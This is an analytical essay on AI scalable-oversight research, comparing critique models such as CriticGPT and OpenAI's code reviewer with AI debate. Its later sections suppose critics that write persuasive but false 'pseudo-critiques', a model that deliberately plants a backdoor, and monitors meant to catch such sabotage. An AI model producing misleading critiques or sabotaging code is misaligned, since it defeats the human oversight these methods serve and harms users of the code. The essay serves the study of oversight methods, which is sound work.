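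The direct comparisons of critique and debate on code all use contest problems, which are self-contained and come with full instructions. But a change to a company's software can depend on files the judge hasn't read and on unwritten requirements. Trębacz needed an hour to find out that some of Codex's comments were right, so a judge of a short exchange could easily back the wrong side.

No known study compares critique with full debate on changes to a real repository, with either people or models as judges. CriticGPT's main experiments used real requests to ChatGPT, but the code's author could not reply to the critic, so it is unknown whether a reply would have helped OpenAI's raters recognise hallucinated bugs or persuaded them to overlook real ones.

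## Why did critique come into use when full debate did not?

Critique was a smaller step than debate. OpenAI could add it to a training process it already had and could test it on code with planted bugs, which probably explains why its researchers built a critic first. AI code reviewers are now in everyday use for a different reason. Developers wanted code review for its own sake, and they would probably have got AI reviewers even if nobody had proposed debate.

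### What the researchers said about the choice

The CriticGPT researchers do not appear to have published a direct explanation of why they chose critique over debate. They gave reasons for using critique, but any comparison with debate is partly inference.

Jan Leike came closest to explaining this. He co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In a podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he listed debate and recursive reward modelling among the typical examples of scalable oversight. He then called a critique model "the simplest assistant model" and the next step up from ordinary RLHF. McAleese and colleagues similarly describe training models to help people evaluate models as "a very direct approach". For code review, Trębacz said the reason was that developers already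 trusted the routine.

The researchers who proposed debate don't seem to see critique as competing with it. In a comment on OpenAI's 2022 announcement of its summary critics, Christiano wrote that helping people notice subtle problems was a critical step in the most realistic current plans for aligning powerful systems. Irving has continued to work on debate.

### The training process already existed

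CriticGPT used the same starting model as ChatGPT, raters from the same pool and nearly the same training steps. McAleese and colleagues say they kept the methods similar to see how much difference training for critique made, but the similarity must also have saved a lot of work.

Critique also suited the way OpenAI had divided the work. Leike told Filan that other teams, probably more than a hundred people, had taken over aligning the company's current products. The superalignment team researched future problems, but wanted to test its techniques by whether they helped align the next model. A critic was easy to hand over to the other teams because its comments could go straight into a form that raters filled in, whereas debate would have required raters to learn a different job.

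Debate could also have reused much of this process, because one model can play both sides and a reward model can learn to predict which side a judge will prefer. CriticGPT also required two additions to the process, the planted bugs and the search procedure.

Training two opposed players creates a further difficulty, because verdicts on their debates go out of date as the players improve. McAleese and colleagues merged ratings collected over several months, from critics of many versions and sizes, into one training set. That is reasonable for critiques, because a comment that correctly identified a bug is still correct months later. But an argument that beat one version of an opponent may lose to a later version, so the developers would have to keep collecting debate verdicts.

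The existing process is a good explanation of why critique came into use first. It made debate less convenient but still practical, and it has little to do with developers' later demand.

### Planted bugs made progress measurable

Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about extending RLHF, describes the difficulty of testing any oversight method. A good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a known right answer. But when people can't judge a task, usually nobody knows the right answer. Leike presents a solution that he credits to William Saunders, the lead author of the 2022 paper on critics. It is a randomised trial with altered answers:

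1. The researchers take a real answer, which need not be perfect.
2. A person or a model adds a subtle flaw, so the researchers know that the altered version is worse.
3. Each evaluator sees one of the two versions, picked at random.
4. Some evaluators get help, and the researchers compare how often each group finds the flaw.

Leike told his audience that if they remembered only one idea from the talk, it should be this one. He preferred it to trials in which experts check the judgements of assisted non-experts because, as he explained to Filan, experts are sometimes wrong and the non-experts need to know something about the subject. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help, but didn't know what to ask it. Leike most wanted to oversee alignment research, where experts are scarce and disagree about a lot.

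Planted flaws can also save a great deal of rating. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure whether critiques made ratings of summaries more accurate. Christiano noted that the effects were small and that a clear result would have taken a huge amount of human time. A standard formula gives an idea of how much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

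n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

ratings. Suppose that critiques raise accuracy from 75% to 78%. Then n is about 3,100. For the rise that Saunders and colleagues found with planted flaws, from 27% to 45%, n is about 110. At ten minutes per rating, the first experiment takes roughly 1,000 hours and the second fewer than 40.

However, Leike meant this trial for any form of oversight, so researchers could also use it to test debate. They could plant a flaw in code, have a judge hear a debate about the code, and check whether the judge learned of the flaw.

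Testing with planted bugs still suits critique better than debate. A critique of altered code succeeds if it names the planted bug. A debate normally ends in a verdict on the whole answer, and nobody knows the right verdict on the unaltered code, since it may contain bugs of its own. Debate researchers therefore mostly used questions with known answers. McAleese and colleagues call the best-known of these tests, multiple-choice questions about stories the judges hadn't read, a "toy setting". They consider it invaluable for early research but write that methods must now be shown to work on more realistic tasks.

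This is the best-documented reason for the researchers' choice. However, the convenient test, finding planted bugs, may have favoured critique partly because it covered the easier half of the job. Critics do well at finding planted bugs, but they gave no significant help on the competition problems, which tested raters' decisions directly.

### What would a four-turn debate have cost?

A debate needs more computing power and more reading than a critique. The training data for CriticGPT allow a rough estimate of how much more. In the examples with planted bugs, the question averaged about 110 tokens, the answer 396 and a model's critique 310.

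Suppose that the critic and the author each speak twice, that each speech is as long as an average critique, and that the models reread the whole exchange before each speech. Computing costs $10 per million tokens, and a rater reads 250 tokens a minute. The speech length, computing price and reading speed are invented.

| | One critique | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 1 | 4 |
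| Tokens the models read and write | 816 | 5,124 |
| Computing cost | 0.8 cents | 5.1 cents |
| Extra text for the rater | 310 tokens | 1,240 tokens |
| Extra reading time | 1.2 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

Neither difference looks decisive. Unassisted reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, which would cost $25 at $30 an hour. An extra four cents of computing and four more minutes of reading are small by comparison. CriticGPT's search also generated 28 samples for each critique, seven times as many outputs as this debate, although many of them only extended an earlier sample.

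Checking a claim takes longer than reading it. Suppose a critique has four comments and each takes five minutes to check. If the author's replies let the rater dismiss two false comments without checking them, the debate saves ten minutes of checking and adds less than four minutes of reading. If the replies instead introduce two new claims that need checking, the debate takes the rater almost 14 minutes longer than the critique. Whether debate takes more time than critique therefore depends on whether replies settle disputes or create new ones, and nobody has measured that with OpenAI's raters.

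Critique has a clearer advantage in training. In one sitting, a rater compared four critiques, three written by models and one the rater's own description of the bug, which together averaged about 1,060 tokens. Ranking four critiques gives six pairwise comparisons, though they aren't independent. A judge of the four-turn debate reads slightly more text and produces one verdict. Raters could also rank alternative speeches in a debate, but they would first have to read the preceding exchange.

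Cost is therefore a weak explanation for why raters don't read debates, and a moderate one for why OpenAI didn't train debaters. Using a model as the judge would remove most of the cost of human labor, but the point of the CriticGPT plan was to have a person decide the outcome.

### A bad comment does limited damage

A critique can be useful even if most of it is wrong. If one of four comments identifies a serious bug, a rater can delete the other three and still rate the code more accurately. Raters working with CriticGPT often deleted comments. OpenAI could also use the length modifier to make the critic more or less cautious, and developers can do the same for the Codex reviewer with written instructions.

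Debate has a more ambitious aim. Its main attraction is the prospect of a guarantee that honesty is the winning strategy, and such a guarantee fails if one of its conditions does. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what would have to be added to debate for it to reward the right behaviour:

- an assurance that training has explored enough possible strategies;
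- a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem;
- good human input.

Even then, the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, in which individual errors do little harm. A company could use debate without a guarantee, as an aid to judgement, but debate would then have to be more helpful than a critique to justify the extra text.

Deleting comments works only if people can recognise the bad ones. Filan asked Leike whether training might produce "pseudo-critiques" that merely sound good to people. People assisted by such a critic would then train the next one, and their judgement could drift further from the truth. Leike called the concern important and valid, and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and testing whether the oversight method caught it.

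Deleting bad comments doesn't help when the critic misses an error. Developers have some protection, because their code also goes through tests and often a colleague's review. Raters have less, since their mistakes go into the reward model and affect every later answer. Tolerance for errors therefore explains fairly well why critics suit developers, but it is a weaker reason to give them to raters.

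### Developers wanted code review anyway

Customers want code review whether or not it makes AI systems safer. Trębacz described how the code reviewer was piloted within her own team, then released across OpenAI and later to outside users. She and her colleagues value outside use partly because it shows how the reviewer performs on unfamiliar code and provides evidence that offline tests can't.

In 2023 Leike discussed the "alignment tax", the usefulness or convenience that a system loses because its developers make it safer. A chatbot with a high tax would struggle against its competitors. But Leike told Filan that OpenAI could accept a higher tax on an AI system that did alignment research inside the company, because that system would not have to compete in the market. OpenAI's code reviewer is different because developers can stop using it. Trębacz and colleagues write that "safety requires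 adoption" and that they optimise for a low safety tax.

Persuading the same developers to use full debate would be hard. They need to know what to fix before they merge a change, and reading a transcript of two models arguing would usually be a slow way to find out.

Yet customers' preferences can explain only why the comments are short, not why there is no debate before they are posted. A company could run a debate without showing it to developers and post only the objections that survive it. Anthropic's reviewer already does part of this by checking its agents' findings before posting them. If Elasky and colleagues' results for contest problems carry over to real code, adding a debate would do little to improve accuracy.

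Demand still best explains the systems now in everyday use, because it accounts for who reads the critiques and why OpenAI and Anthropic both sell them. It doesn't explain the 2022 work on summaries or the plan to give CriticGPT to raters.

### Would AI code review have come without debate research?

Critique models would probably have come into use without the research on debate. McAleese and colleagues cite two earlier systems that used deep learning to review code, one from 2018, the year "AI safety via debate" appeared, and one from 2022. They class both as attempts to improve code written by people, outside the research on scalable oversight.

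Stronger models then made the task much easier. Even without training as a critic, ChatGPT caught more planted bugs than OpenAI's raters did. Anthropic and Meta have also built AI reviewers, which suggests common causes, such as more capable models and a growing amount of code to review.

There is some evidence of influence at OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT and similar research "shaped our methods". In the talk, Trębacz presented code review as scalable oversight in practice. She also said that OpenAI designed the reviewer's training to work the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, because agents write a growing share of code. A company that only wanted to sell a developer tool might have had less reason to study whether the reviewer keeps up with the model that writes the code.

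Oversight research probably changed how OpenAI built and tested its code reviewer, but such reviewers would probably have existed without it. This weakens the claim that code reviewers are the part of debate that came into use. Critics that help raters fit that description better, but there is no public confirmation that raters use them.

### Did debate's mixed results justify waiting?

By 2024, debate had helped judges in some experiments where the text was hidden from them, but had done less well when they could see all the material. Researchers had also known about the obfuscated arguments problem since 2020. A company could reasonably have decided to wait for better evidence before adopting debate.

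The CriticGPT researchers cite debate's positive results on reading comprehension and warn that a single critique may be substantially weaker than debate, so they don't appear to have chosen critique because they thought it worked as well. Their complaint is about how realistic the tests of debate were. The most direct evidence that a critique can do as well as a full debate came from Elasky and colleagues in 2026, too late to have influenced the choice.

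The results for critique were also mixed. Christiano called the 2022 experiments a promising "sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration of the approach. OpenAI developed CriticGPT anyway, so uncertain results alone didn't stop it from pursuing a method.

The newer findings give companies a reason not to switch to full debate now. Elasky and colleagues recommend a single independent critique as a cheaper way to label answers. They add that the extra speeches in a debate might still be valuable in training, which they did not test.

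Other researchers have kept working on debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about supervising models in areas people don't fully understand, presents debate between AI systems with a human moderator as the group's main agenda. UK AISI says it aims to "dramatically scale up" research on debate. Debate's mixed results are therefore at most a partial explanation for its absence from products.

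### Did staff changes matter?

CriticGPT came from the scalable oversight group in OpenAI's superalignment team. Leike managed the team and, according to the paper, motivated the use of code and of deliberately inserted bugs. He did this work while at OpenAI, according to a footnote, but had left by the time the paper appeared.

Leike's departure can't explain why OpenAI chose critique. The company had published its work on models that critique summaries in 2022, and Leike was describing the critique model as the next step a year before CriticGPT was announced, so his influence, if anything, favoured critique.

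Staff changes could have affected OpenAI's plan to give critics to its raters, but little is publicly known about what became of it. McAleese and colleagues had also proposed further research, such as long-term studies of how critics affect raters' productivity and the quality of the resulting models. Losing the person who managed the project may have made such research less likely. This is an inference from timing, and OpenAI may equally have continued the work without announcing it.

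There was also some continuity among the researchers. Trębacz, one of the six people who wrote the CriticGPT paper, is one of six people named as authors on the 2025 post about the Codex reviewer. Sam Arnesen is also named on it. Elasky and colleagues built their experiments on debate software by Samuel Arnesen, and if this is the same person, at least one researcher moved from debate to code review.

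Leike went on to lead a team at Anthropic that works on scalable oversight. Anthropic has also released a code reviewer but, as far as is publicly known, no product based on debate. Because the outcome was the same at both companies, it is less likely that staff changes at OpenAI were a major cause.

### Is a reviewer that developers like also a good safety check?

Developers favoured reviewers that were worth their time. Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall to make their reviewer practical, arguing that people bypass impractical defences. In a hypothetical example, a thorough reviewer reports 80% of serious bugs, but developers read only 30% of its comments. A more selective reviewer reports 50%, and developers read 90% of its comments. If the chance of reading a comment doesn't depend on the bug, developers learn of 24% of serious bugs from the first reviewer and 45% from the second.

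This argument works well for ordinary mistakes. It is less convincing for rare disasters, such as a model that deliberately inserts a backdoor. Under OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment, even very weak suspicions are worth reporting in such cases. Suppose that a backdoor would cause 100,000 minutes of work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth posting if its chance of being right exceeds 15/100,010, or about one in 6,700. But developers would stop reading the comments after thousands of false alarms.

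Selecting for precision also widens the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it reports, because the reviewer is trained to post only its more confident findings. Leike told Filan that a large gap would be "very worrying", because many problems could slip through. He hoped that a small gap would offer some protection against sabotage. If one copy of a model could plant a backdoor, another copy could presumably recognise it, and would report it if the gap was small.

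The measures OpenAI uses could add to the problem. Positive reactions and code changes show whether developers found a comment useful, but cannot show whether a backdoor went unnoticed. Trębacz acknowledged that relying on such figures could bias the work towards what OpenAI can measure and away from the worst cases.

Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's reviewer as one layer of defence alongside others, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning or examine its internal activity. Their training checks favour recall over precision. Developers can change the reviewer's instructions to make the same model search more aggressively in sensitive code.

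A company could also separate the two jobs after deployment. The reviewer would show developers its high-confidence findings and send lower-confidence ones about serious harm to a security team, or to a slower model with more time to investigate. Developers would still see few false alarms, while the security team could tolerate many more. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI keeps the findings its reviewer doesn't post.
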